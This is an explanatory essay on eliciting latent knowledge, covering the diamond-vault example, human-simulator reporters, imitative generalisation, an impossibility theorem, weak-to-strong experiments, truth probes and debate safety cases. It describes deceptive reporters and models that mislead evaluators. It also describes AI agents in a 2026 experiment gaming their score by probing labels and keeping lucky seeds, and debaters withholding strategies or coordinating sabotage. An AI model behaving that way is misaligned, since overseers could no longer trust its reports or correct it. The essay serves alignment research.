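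People can't follow most of the action sequences, so they judge by the video. Suppose one sequence ends with the diamond gone and a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it. The predicted video still appears to show the diamond in place, so the system has as much reason to choose this sequence as one that keeps the diamond safe. Extra cameras would make the trick harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

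If the predictor gets the video right by taking the screen into account, something in its computation must represent the screen. The developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in words. If people ask whether the diamond is still there and the reporter answers "no", they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

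### The direct translator and the human simulator

The simplest way to train the reporter is to start with cases that people can judge confidently. A weak AI system operates the vault, and any tampering with the camera is clumsy enough for anyone to notice. People watch and answer the questions, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter until it gives the same answers. The developers then hope that the reporter stays honest when a much more capable system operates the vault.

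To find out what might go wrong, Christiano and colleagues imagined that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show which facts depend on which. Once some of the facts are known, the rules of probability give the chances of the others. The person's diagram might include the diamond's location, with possible values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". The predictor's diagram might instead have a separate entry for what is at each point in space.

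One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's entries into the person's terms. It finds the diamond among the points and reports whether the diamond is inside the vault. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video from the predictor's entries, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. When a screen hides the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is still there.

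The video fooled nobody in the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers on those cases and have the same loss, and gradient descent could produce either. To tell them apart, the developers would need training cases in which a person watching the video would be wrong and somebody else knows the truth.

### A builder, a breaker and three kinds of label

Christiano and colleagues looked for such cases by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible world in which that training produces a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better. The builder may ask for more detail and try to show that this world makes no sense. If that fails, the builder has to propose another training method.

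The breaker's world must be plausible but can be unlikely. Real networks almost certainly do not reason with one tidy Bayes net, but a method that fails on a predictor that reasons that way is not guaranteed to work. The researchers set this standard because they feared that a method that works for systems of about human ability might fail soon after systems pass that level, leaving little time to find a replacement. Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

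The builder's first proposal uses an observer's labels, and the human simulator defeats it. In the second, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the observer, and then labels the result. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets this case wrong, and training will push it towards something better.

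But the improved reporter might simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses, and its answer would then match the operator's label. Sometimes the operator's trick might fool the predictor too, but then the direct translator would also be wrong, so it gains no advantage. Later, the system that runs the vault finds a plan to corrupt the camera's memory through an effect in transistors. No person knows the physics, and the conditions that produce the effect look harmless. The simulated person therefore finds nothing suspicious, and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

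In the third proposal, AI assistants built with debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling help the operator learn new physics. Christiano and colleagues grant that these methods have many potential problems, but they assume the best case, in which the assistants do science effectively and describe their results honestly, as far as their abilities and the available time and resources allow. "Doing science" here covers all the normal ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. An operator who has learned about the transistor effect can use it to steal the diamond during training and label the case correctly. A reporter that relies only on the old physics will fail on that case.

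### The counterexample

The breaker's answer to assisted science rests on five premises:

1. Gradient descent has given the predictor a fact that improves its predictions and that no person knows.
2. People can correctly label training cases that turn on this fact only once they have learned it.
3. Even with perfect assistants, people learn by doing science, which means making changes to their picture of the world that they understand.
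4. Gradient descent makes changes whether or not anyone understands them. The two processes may therefore need very different amounts of computation to learn the same fact, and for some facts science may need far more.
5. A solution may cost only a little more computation than training the predictor alone.

If all five hold, people may run out of computation before they learn the fact. The breaker's reporter then simulates the best-informed people possible within the budget. Its answers match every training label but are wrong when a plan exploits what those people never learned.

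Suppose, with invented numbers, that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and the developers can use 10 more to make the reporter honest. Their assistants use the 10 units to discover 200 new facts about cameras, locks and software, and the operator turns them into training cases. They miss the one fact that matters, the transistor effect, because assisted science would need 400 units to find it. Gradient descent already learned it during the predictor's 100 units of training. The human simulator can pass every training case by imitating people who know the 200 new facts.

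Using the 400 units would solve this particular case, but would bring the total to 500 units instead of 110. If the transistor effect had required 8 units, the original budget would have been enough. The assistants are equally honest and skilled whether it requires 400 units or 8.

For the bridge network, this makes success with the brittle steel less certain than it seemed. Somebody would first have to pick out the combination of salt, cold and light loads from all the possible ones, and the argument doesn't show whether they could do that within the agency's budget. The slip on page 400 doesn't raise this problem, because finding it requires no new knowledge about the world.

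### Why the budget matters

The fifth premise is that a solution must be competitive, a condition Christiano and colleagues set for themselves. A system with a competitive solution needs little more computation than the same system without it. Once finished, it must also run in about the same time and predict about as well when nobody is asking it questions. They worried that developers would have a strong incentive to skip a solution with a large overhead.

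This condition is much stricter than the fixed multiple Christiano had hoped for in his work on universality. Ideally, the extra cost would even grow more slowly than the predictor's cost. If it grew with the square root of the predictor's cost, a predictor 100 times as expensive would need only 10 times as much extra spending, so the extra cost would fall from 10% of the predictor's cost to 1%.

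One proposal in the online discussion of the ELK report was to reward the predictor for having internal parts that people can match to familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. The reply was that this might keep the predictor from using the most efficient concepts, so a developer who dropped the requirement would get a better system. Christiano added that a vague reward for interesting internal parts might just produce parts that look interesting. Making the reporter more expensive is less of a problem. If it costs a tenth as much to train as the predictor, doubling its cost raises the total from 110 units to 120.

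In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center opened the builder's side of the game to the public, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. The rules, set out in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, required entrants to deal with all existing counterexamples, including any that the organisers posted in response to other people's ideas. The first batch contained 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, eight of whom received a total of $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The Center received 197 proposals in all and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

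### How much the argument establishes

The evidence for the fourth premise is an intuition about the protein program AlphaFold. Christiano and colleagues compare training a more powerful future version of it with training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would cost significantly more, but they report no measurement. (Researchers have since gathered some evidence on what people can learn from trained networks and how much work it takes.)

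The comparison also concerns explanation, but the vault's owners only need to know whether the diamond is there, and a correct "no" without a reason would be enough. Explanation matters only because of the second premise, that the people who write the labels have no other way to find out the truth. That premise fails if somebody can open the vault and look, because they can then label the case correctly without any new physics. Similarly, a laboratory can measure a protein's shape without explaining it. Christiano and colleagues disregard such checks, as they do extra cameras, because a capable enough system might find a plan that defeats them all.

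Christiano and colleagues say that either gradient descent or science could be more efficient for a given kind of knowledge. They think science is an unusually good candidate for being more efficient when the difference is a deep one in physics, such as when an AI system reasons about atoms and people reason about solid objects. A law of nature is short, and a few experiments may be enough to find it. The premise that gradient descent is more efficient is more convincing for knowledge made up of many small regularities, like the bridge network's pattern across thousands of readings.

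According to a footnote, someone might still defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. But the builder would have to find a contradiction in the answers of a breaker who simply says "no" each time the builder asks whether people could learn a given fact in some particular way. Nobody has to say what the fact is, which makes the breaker's position easy to defend but also limits what the argument shows. It shows that assisted science isn't guaranteed to keep up with gradient descent, but it gives no estimate of how often science would fall behind, or by how much.

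The answer also depends on how many facts people have to learn. In the example, they have 10 units and don't know which of the predictor's many unfamiliar facts a future plan will exploit. If they knew in advance that the danger lay in the transistors, they could use all 10 units to study those. But if they had to learn thousands of facts, 10 units would not be enough, even if each fact took little effort.

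### Whether a debate could bring the fact out

In one online exchange about ELK, a reader suggested that the missing knowledge is simple: there is a screen in front of the camera, and anyone who heard this would reject the plan. So the knowledge does not look like Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

The reply was that the fact is simple to state but may be very hard to justify. Suppose the predictor's Bayes net works but nobody can say why. To convince a judge that the diamond is gone, a debater would have to show that the net describes reality well and that it implies the diamond is gone. The evidence for the first claim is how well the net fits an enormous amount of data, and debate does not work well with this kind of evidence.

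In complexity theory terms, the judge's decision may depend on a polynomial-size fragment of an exponential-size calculation. The judge can read the fragment, but there may be no short proof that it is the right one, and a different fragment, such as a list of everything in the room that looks normal, would lead the judge to the opposite decision. The aim of ELK is for the model to report truthfully on whichever fragments people know how to ask about, instead of inventing them.

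This gives a second reason to doubt that debate would reveal the transistor effect, besides the possibility that the assistants might never find it within the budget. A debater might know of the effect and still be unable to make a case that a judge could check.

### Cheaper science, weaker systems

One reply is to train the assistants jointly with the predictor so that they share its features, as Christiano had considered in his work on universality. Christiano and colleagues expect that a practical version of assisted science would probably include this, but say that their counterexample does not depend on such details. That is true of the argument's form, since the breaker can assume that learning the transistor effect takes as many resources as the counterexample needs. It is less clear for real systems, where shared features might make the effect much easier to learn. If sharing reduced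 the resources needed from 400 units to 60, the problem would remain, but if it reduced them to 8, the developers would have enough to solve it.

Developers could also accept a much less capable system. When asked for a solution of this kind in a discussion of the ELK prize, Christiano suggested training the model to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen. People could still use science and debate to improve their predictions. The vault's predictor would then have no knowledge of transistors that people using these methods lacked. It could not plan a theft that relied on the effect or recognise one planned by somebody else.

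Another suggestion was to make the layers of a network communicate in ordinary language. Christiano thought this could be safe if people trained each part to carry out a process they understood, but it would then have roughly the same limits as amplification and debate. He thought it might still be enough if things went well or developers showed a lot of restraint. If developers optimised the messages for good results, the words might no longer mean what they appeared to, and the danger would return.

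Even unlimited computation might not make assisted science work. Christiano said that such methods feel as if they would work with enough computation, which is why the ELK report had to stress the computational budget. But he guessed that helping people improve their understanding would fail anyway without a lot more work, for stranger and less obvious reasons. In the worst case, he did not expect a very slow solution to be much easier to find than a fast one.

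A more practical hope is that developers won't need to apply these methods to the most powerful systems. They could use debate or recursive reward modelling on weaker systems, whose work still divides into pieces people understand, and have those systems help solve the rest of the problem. Christiano and colleagues describe this as one of two views that optimists about AI safety seem to hold. The other is that ELK will be easy in practice.

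The counterexample does not refute this hope, because a system only a little ahead of its overseers may know few facts that would take them too much work to learn. But the plan requires that such systems can do useful safety research and that developers hold back stronger ones until the research is done. Christiano and colleagues would prefer a solution that does not depend on either condition, because progress might be fast and developers might not coordinate. They add that knowing where ELK fails would help people judge how far to trust debate on weaker systems.

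### Imitative generalisation

If gradient descent is good at learning about the world, people might be able to use it to improve their own beliefs. Christiano suggested a way to do this in 2020, shortly after he described inaccessible information, and Barnes explained a simplified version in 2021 under the name imitative generalisation. Computers search for the set of notes, z, that would most help people make predictions, so nobody has to think of the right hypothesis.

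Suppose there are past cases x₁, x₂ and so on, with known outcomes y₁, y₂ and so on. The search looks for the notes that make this sum as large as possible:

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P_H(z) is the probability a person gives the notes before seeing the data. P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability a person who assumes the notes are true gives the actual outcome of case i. The Σ adds up the second term over all the cases. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, if the cases are independent, the highest-scoring notes are the ones the person would find most probable after studying all the data with perfect care. The person doesn't have to do this, because they only judge how plausible the notes are and what the notes imply about one case at a time. Models learn to imitate those judgements so that the search can use them millions of times.

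Barnes illustrates this with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky happens to be standing on snow. An ordinary network might learn that a picture with a lot of white at the bottom shows a husky, and then fail on a husky on grass. Imagine 50 labelled photographs and three possible sets of notes, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Notes | P_H(z) | Probability of each correct label | Total score |
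|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | 90% | −9.9 |
| A husky is any picture with a white lower half | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | −16.8 |
| A husky is any dog with pointed ears | 1 in 50 | 80% | −15.1 |

The first two sets of notes fit the photographs equally well, so the person uses common sense to choose between them. The third seems the most plausible at first sight but fits worse. People then use the chosen notes to label a random sample of the new photographs, including huskies on grass, and a network learns from those labels how to label the rest. Because people have already applied the notes to huskies on grass, the network only has to label photographs of the same kind as those it learned from.

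The same search could find that salt, cold and light loads matter together, even if no scientist had proposed it. Suppose engineers give a note about brittle steel a probability of one in a million, which lowers its score by 13.8 points. If the note raises the probability they give to the actual outcome from 50% to 90% for just 200 bridges, it gains about 118 points, so the search would still select it.

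Notes that cover everything a large network knows could not fit on a few pages, so Christiano imagined a whole library and proposed that people consult it through amplification or debate. Two debaters would argue about what to predict if everything in the library is true, quoting only the passages they need. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes discussed how imitative generalisation could add to debate in this way. A debater could then rely on a passage because the notes as a whole predict well, without proving it step by step. Christiano thought the approach might solve the problem of inaccessible information.

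The practical difficulties are severe. Finding the best notes might be much harder than training a network on the data directly, which would exceed the budget again. Gradient descent works on numbers and can't be applied directly to text, so Barnes suggested that people could propose changes to the notes and a model could learn to imitate them. One commenter doubted that people can give a sensible probability to a long list of connected claims. The reply was that people could get help from AI and would only need to judge whether a change makes the notes more or less plausible.

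Some knowledge is also hard to write down. Barnes considers a blind person labelling the photographs from text alone. The notes would have to explain how to find edges by arithmetic on individual pixels, and would be extremely long. It would be easier to give the person a network with labelled parts, such as "this unit responds to dog ears". According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano later moved towards notes that reflect the structure of the ordinary network, and Irving thought in 2022 that the notes would probably end up as the network's weights. The same work quotes Barnes as saying that no version they had in mind "actually seems like it would work".

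### Ontology mismatch

Christiano and colleagues again assumed that the technical problems could be solved, and gave the breaker another counterexample. The builder hopes that the search will add transistor physics to people's picture of the world without changing the rest. But the notes that predict best may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. With these notes, people could predict the video perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room. The word "diamond" might also remain in the notes but refer to something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

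This is an ontology mismatch, a case in which the model's concepts don't match people's. The easiest example to picture is a model that works with atoms while people think about solid objects, though Christiano and colleagues don't consider this very likely. A model might also use large-scale patterns to forecast what a society will do, without representing what any individual believes or wants. The researchers worry most about messier cases, in which a model's internal workings don't resemble anything a person would recognise as a concept. Large language models already contain much that nobody can interpret, though they may still turn out to reason mostly in human concepts.

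Even when an AI system's model doesn't match human concepts, some answers to a question in human terms can be better than others. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI system's model contains viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party. If they caught a virus from each other, the most useful answer to "was there miasma?" is yes, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word for. If someone poisoned them, the answer is no, although the pattern looks the same. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a borderline case because the idea of miasma is too vague to support many clear answers. The diamond is a clear case, and a correct reporter would need a similar match between the model's contents and the word "diamond".

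Their reply to the breaker is that people may easily recognise such a match once they have the model in front of them. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program, a computer that can run it, and a way to turn its output into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules on their own. With the program to examine, they could watch how it produces a picture of a familiar street, try different ways to match its variables to people and objects, and perhaps finish within a few years. The right match might make sense of everything at once.

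This is also a reply to the original efficiency argument, in which it took 400 units to discover the transistor effect without looking inside the predictor. If people could find the same effect by inspecting the finished network for 8 units, science would only be needed to explain what gradient descent had already found. The idea resembles Christiano's earlier bridging hypotheses and has the same weakness, since someone still has to find the right match.

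Christiano and colleagues did not think the hope solved the problem. People and their assistants would have a model that predicts well, but they would still need a reporter to connect it to the things they care about, which was the original problem. If they trained that reporter on cases they could already judge, they might get a human simulator again. The researchers wanted a description of how people could tell, for any model they might face, that a proposed connection was correct. Even a procedure too slow to use would have been progress, but the researchers did not have one.

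## Whether correct feedback guarantees honest answers, from 2021

Even if debate or amplification gave people the right judgement on every question used to train a model, the model could still have learned to give whatever answer its judges would accept, because on those questions the acceptable answer and the true one are the same. Christiano and colleagues made this argument informally in 2021 with the direct translator and the human simulator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned it into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Other researchers have tested what models learn from limited supervision.

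### Truth, honesty and what people can see

Friedl and colleagues draw the training set-up as a causal influence diagram, which shows what depends on what. An arrow between two facts means that the first helps to cause the second. An arrow into a model's answer comes from something the model can see when it answers. A simple diagram for the bridge network would have five parts:

- Y, whether a cable inside the deck has corroded
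- M, the sensor readings, which depend on Y
- D, the model's answer, which depends on M
- E, the inspectors' verdict, which also depends on M
- U, the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 if it doesn't

The diagram has no arrow from Y to U because nobody has opened the deck, so the reward can't depend directly on the cable. A fact is observable to somebody if an arrow leads from it to their decision, and latent for them otherwise. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable to Johann Galle in 1846, when he pointed a telescope at it.

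The latent knowledge people want from a model concerns facts they cannot observe directly. The model may be able to observe such a fact, or it may be better than they are at inferring it from the same data. For example, a drone and its operator may both receive a laser scan that only the drone's software can interpret.

An answer is truthful if it matches the fact, and honest if it is the model's own best guess. An honest answer is the value y that maximises

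P_A(Y = y | M)

where P_A stands for probabilities in the model's own picture of the world. If a football referee repeats a linesman's mistaken offside call, the referee is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen took bribes and overrules a correct call.

### Where rewarding truth is enough

Developers usually can't read a model's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty itself, but they can reward true answers to questions they can settle. Suppose the road agency opens the decks of some bridges and rewards the model for each correct answer about the cables. If the model gives corrosion a 70% chance, it should expect "corroded" to be rewarded 70% of the time and "sound" 30% of the time. The honest answer is therefore more likely to be rewarded, even though it will sometimes be wrong. This remains true if the feedback contains random errors. If the agency's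 records are wrong for one bridge in ten, at random, the honest answer is still rewarded 66% of the time.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that truth and honesty coincide for a capable enough model, provided its observations always determine the answer. Their proof relies on an earlier theorem by two of the co-authors, Richens and Everitt. The theorem states that, in suitable environments, a model that makes nearly the best choice however circumstances change must have learned a nearly accurate causal picture of the world.

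By contrast, when the model can predict the errors in its feedback, training rewards it for repeating them. Suppose inspectors call a bridge sound whenever fresh concrete covers a crack. A model that has learned this is rewarded for answering "sound" even when its best guess is that the bridge is cracked. Friedl and colleagues prove that under such feedback every model that performs optimally in training is dishonest. They call such a model an evaluation simulator, which is a human simulator whose evaluator need not be a person.

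### Perfect feedback and two possible models

The impossibility theorem concerns error-free feedback. For example, if inspectors judged 1,000 training bridges correctly, an honest model with the necessary knowledge and an evaluation simulator would both score 1,000 out of 1,000. But if the models then assessed ten bridges with a hidden fault that would fool the inspectors, the honest model would report all ten faults and the simulator would report none.

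The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. It also assumes that the training procedure is indifferent between models that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The procedure may therefore produce the simulator.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a reward for being right with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. The two rewards have the same best policies in training but different ones elsewhere, so a model that always pursues agreement looks perfect until the evaluator errs. The third condition already contains much of the conclusion. The theorem is useful mainly for identifying an assumption that a solution would have to violate.

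The usual ways of getting people to reveal private information don't help with AI models. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, because the winner actually receives it. A model in everyday use gets no reward for its answers, so its honesty has to carry over from training.

### "With certainty" and "only on agent behaviour"

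Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. Because the claim is only about certainty, the theorem would hold whether training produced a simulator half the time or once in a million runs. The third condition would no longer describe developers who had good evidence that gradient descent favours honest models. Christiano had offered guesses both ways about which model training favours, since the simulator may be simpler but may need more computation.

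The other qualifier matters because two models can give identical answers for different reasons. Feedback on their internal workings might distinguish them, and Friedl and colleagues suggest studying such feedback in future work.

Debate might still elicit honest answers if debaters can inspect each other's internals. In the diagram, inspection adds an arrow from the model's internal computation to the judge's verdict. Alice might show the judge that part of Bob's network tracks corrosion and that his answer doesn't use it. But she has to recognise that part, and the judge has to be able to check her claims about it. If the reward still depends only on the verdict, the theorem still applies wherever inspection fails to expose a simulator in training and the judge would err later. The theorem doesn't address whether inspection works well enough, which depends on the networks and judges.

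The proof also assumes that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so it does not address ontology mismatch. The results on capable models assume that an answer does not change the facts that determine its reward. A warning may break that assumption if it leads the agency to repair a bridge and so prevents the predicted failure.

### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

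The best-known evidence that real models learn to give answers that judges accept came from Wen and colleagues in 2024. Training raised evaluators' approval of a model's answers, but the answers' correctness barely changed. Among programs that were wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 29.6% before and 47.9% after. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem.

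The experiment did not test perfect feedback, because the programming model earned its reward by passing only the two simplest tests for each problem. A model could therefore learn exactly which errors the reward would miss, as it could if the inspectors made predictable mistakes.

The evidence has also become weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and concluded that many of the findings may be due largely to major bugs, which they thought made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a blog post on their review, they say they do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. However, the original figures are a poor guide to how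 strongly ordinary training produces the effect.

### Strong students with weak teachers

Researchers can study generalisation more directly by letting a weak model supervise a strong one. The weak model takes the place of people, and the researchers keep the correct answers to themselves to see what the strong model learns. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a procedure with three steps, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes:

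1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a large model, the student, on answers that the weak supervisor gives.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. This is the ceiling.

The result is a number called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

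For instance, the weak supervisor might be right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The PGR is then 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor's answers, errors included, would have a PGR of 0, and one that did as well as a model trained on correct answers would have a PGR of 1.

A positive PGR means that the student does not fully simulate its supervisor. On 100 two-choice questions, a student with 72 right answers must disagree with a supervisor with 60 right answers at least 12 times, and training counts each disagreement as an error. This is consistent with the theorem about predictable mistakes, because that theorem concerns models that perform optimally and real students stop short of that point. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory that too much optimisation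 can make the student rely too heavily on the weak labels. It also identifies the supervisor's error as a main limit.

Burns and colleagues found that students did better on most of their datasets when the loss also encouraged the students to be confident in their own predictions. This helps when a student already has the right concept and the labels only need to indicate which concept to use. But *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the performance gap recovered (PGR) by ordinary training fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student's ceiling. If the same trend held when people supervised far more capable systems, they would recover a shrinking share of what those systems could do.

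### Letting AI agents search for a better method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for a better training method to close the gap in 2026. The weak supervisor had about half a billion weights and the student about four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97, using 800 hours of agent time at a total cost of about $18,000.

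The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming questions. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had not drawn out the larger model's own judgements well enough, having tried only one simple way of asking for them.

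The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On some questions, they submitted predictions with one answer changed and worked out the correct label from whether the score went up. They tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. On programming questions, they ran the code to see if it worked. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks and recommend testing any method the agents find on entirely new datasets.

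Even without the tricks, the search depended on information that would be missing in the hardest cases. Every submitted method got a score based on correct answers, so the agents could discard those that failed. Nobody could compute that score for the bridge network's unexplained pattern. A method found on questions with known answers would have to transfer to questions without them, so the gap between judged and unjudged questions would reappear in the choice of method. The tasks were also ones that people can do, and a model may have learned the relevant human concepts from human writing before the experiment began.

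### Reading the network instead of its answers

One way to look past a model's behaviour is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed a probe in 2022 that needs no correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with a yes-or-no question and feeds the model two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₁ and p₂. Training then looks for a probe that makes this loss small, on average over many questions:

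(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, since exactly one version is true. The second penalises a probe that avoids contradiction by giving both versions 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25 and two of 0.9 give 1.45. The hope is that truth is one of the few features in the network that behave this way.

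The loss uses no human judgements, so the probe isn't rewarded for agreeing with people. But what a person would believe is also consistent, since someone who thinks the vault is safe will accept "yes" and reject "no". If the network represents such beliefs clearly, the probe may find them instead of the truth. The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so researchers need outside information to tell which is which.

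EleutherAI, a research group that has built on the method, explains why asking a language model is not enough. These models first learn to continue text written by people, who often say false things, so the most likely continuation may not be the most truthful. A probe might find the truth even when that continuation is false.

In 2026, the agents in the Anthropic experiment used contrast-consistent search in one of their best methods. They gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak supervisor agreed, and used the supervisor's majority view to decide which side of the probe meant "true". They also adjusted the student to answer confidently and consistently when the two options changed places. The full method reached a PGR of 0.93. This shows that information inside a model can help correct a weak supervisor's labels, though the method had several other parts and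 the agents had selected it using correct answers.

Other probes learn from examples with known answers. They include the classifiers that recovered correct answers from models trained to answer wrongly when the name "Bob" appears, and those that Gekhman and colleagues used to find hidden knowledge. Their results are encouraging for facts that people have already checked, but on facts that nobody has checked, such a probe may track either the truth or what people believe, like any other reporter. A simple probe has the advantage of being too small to compute what a person would think, so it can reproduce people's beliefs only if the network already represents them.

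An earlier probe had detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when it saw a trigger, ranking a bad output above a good one 99.3% of the time. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on a harder case, their own models, whose misleading answers were a side effect of training. It did little better than guessing. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues reported make this result hard to interpret. The probe might also have failed because the models had no latent knowledge that their programs were wrong.

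A good test therefore has to establish that a model knows the answer, that it doesn't report it, and that the probe finds it for the right reason. *MechELK* (2026) describes an evaluation that comes closer to this. It uses 1,200 factual questions with models trained to answer them wrongly, and counts false alarms as well as successes. It also includes simpler probes that don't check whether the feature they read affects what the model does. Such probes may pick up information that is present in a network but plays no part in its predictions. People already know the answers to all 1,200 questions, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the method transfers to facts people don't know.

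### From reporters to explanations

Since its 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center has worked less on training reporters and more on explaining what networks do. One of its proposals, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to check whether a model produced an output for the usual reason. In ordinary training cases, the vault's predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If it predicts the same picture because of a screen, the explanation that fitted the training cases no longer holds, and the system can raise an alarm without anyone first translating the screen into human terms.

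The Center also needs a definition of a good explanation. Formal proofs about large networks are probably infeasible, so the Center's researchers have studied heuristic explanations, which give reasons to expect a network to behave in a certain way without proving that it will. In a 2024 post for the Center, Jacob Hilton described a way to score these explanations, called surprise accounting. The score adds how surprising the explanation's details are to how surprising the network's behaviour remains to someone who accepts the explanation. A lower total is better, and an explanation that merely lists every output does not lower it.

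This approach could help even with a pattern that matches no human concept, since a warning that something unusual has happened does not require describing the pattern. The road agency would still not know what the pattern means. An unfamiliar reason may also be harmless, and too many false alarms would make the warnings useless.

### What a safety case would need from training

A 2025 safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute shows how heuristic explanations and debate might fit into a larger argument for safety. The sketch is about an AI agent that does research for its developer in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and returns something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

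A sound debate game makes honesty the best strategy for both sides, but training still has to find that strategy. Buhl and colleagues note that a plateau in training results would show only that small changes no longer help the debaters, and a very different strategy might work much better. They worry in particular about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a debater might know a winning argument about brittle steel but never use it. Gradient descent would then have no successful example to learn from, and both sides would appear to have run out of arguments.

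The safety case therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, evidence that the debaters are not missing large rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and train the other to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, it was probably playing well already. Researchers might also use heuristic explanations to tell whether training stopped because play was good or because the debaters failed to explore. Buhl and colleagues are hopeful about such methods but say nobody yet knows how to provide robust guarantees.

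The safety case deals with new situations by continuing to train the agent after deployment. The developer uses debates to assess the agent's answers and actions while it is in use, and updates it at regular intervals. This partly answers the impossibility theorem, because the model no longer has to generalise from judged questions to unjudged ones, but only if the judgements stay accurate in the new situations. If people make predictable mistakes there, further training rewards the model for matching those mistakes. To save people's time, the judge in most debates would be a model that imitates human judgement, so the safety case also needs evidence that this imitation is accurate.

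Continued training also takes time to correct an error. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total loss over T decisions that is proportional to

ρk√T + ρεT

Here ρ is the most harm a single decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, and ε is the error rate that remains after training. Dividing by T gives a bound on the average loss per decision, which falls towards a multiple of ρε as T grows but never below it. The argument therefore applies only to low-stakes settings, where serious harm would take many bad decisions.

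A low average error rate is not enough to rule out sabotage without evidence about how the errors cluster. If an agent takes 200 actions with an independent 1% chance of error on each, it makes two errors on average and has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of making ten or more. An agent that made ten errors in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same average. If ten errors were enough to sabotage a research project, the second agent could succeed in one run out of five. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and they acknowledge that the argument fails if the agent can coordinate its errors across separate runs.

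*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly used it to justify a system after building it. Continued training partly follows the older practice, but the debate sketch still depends on techniques that don't exist yet. Buhl and colleagues themselves say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

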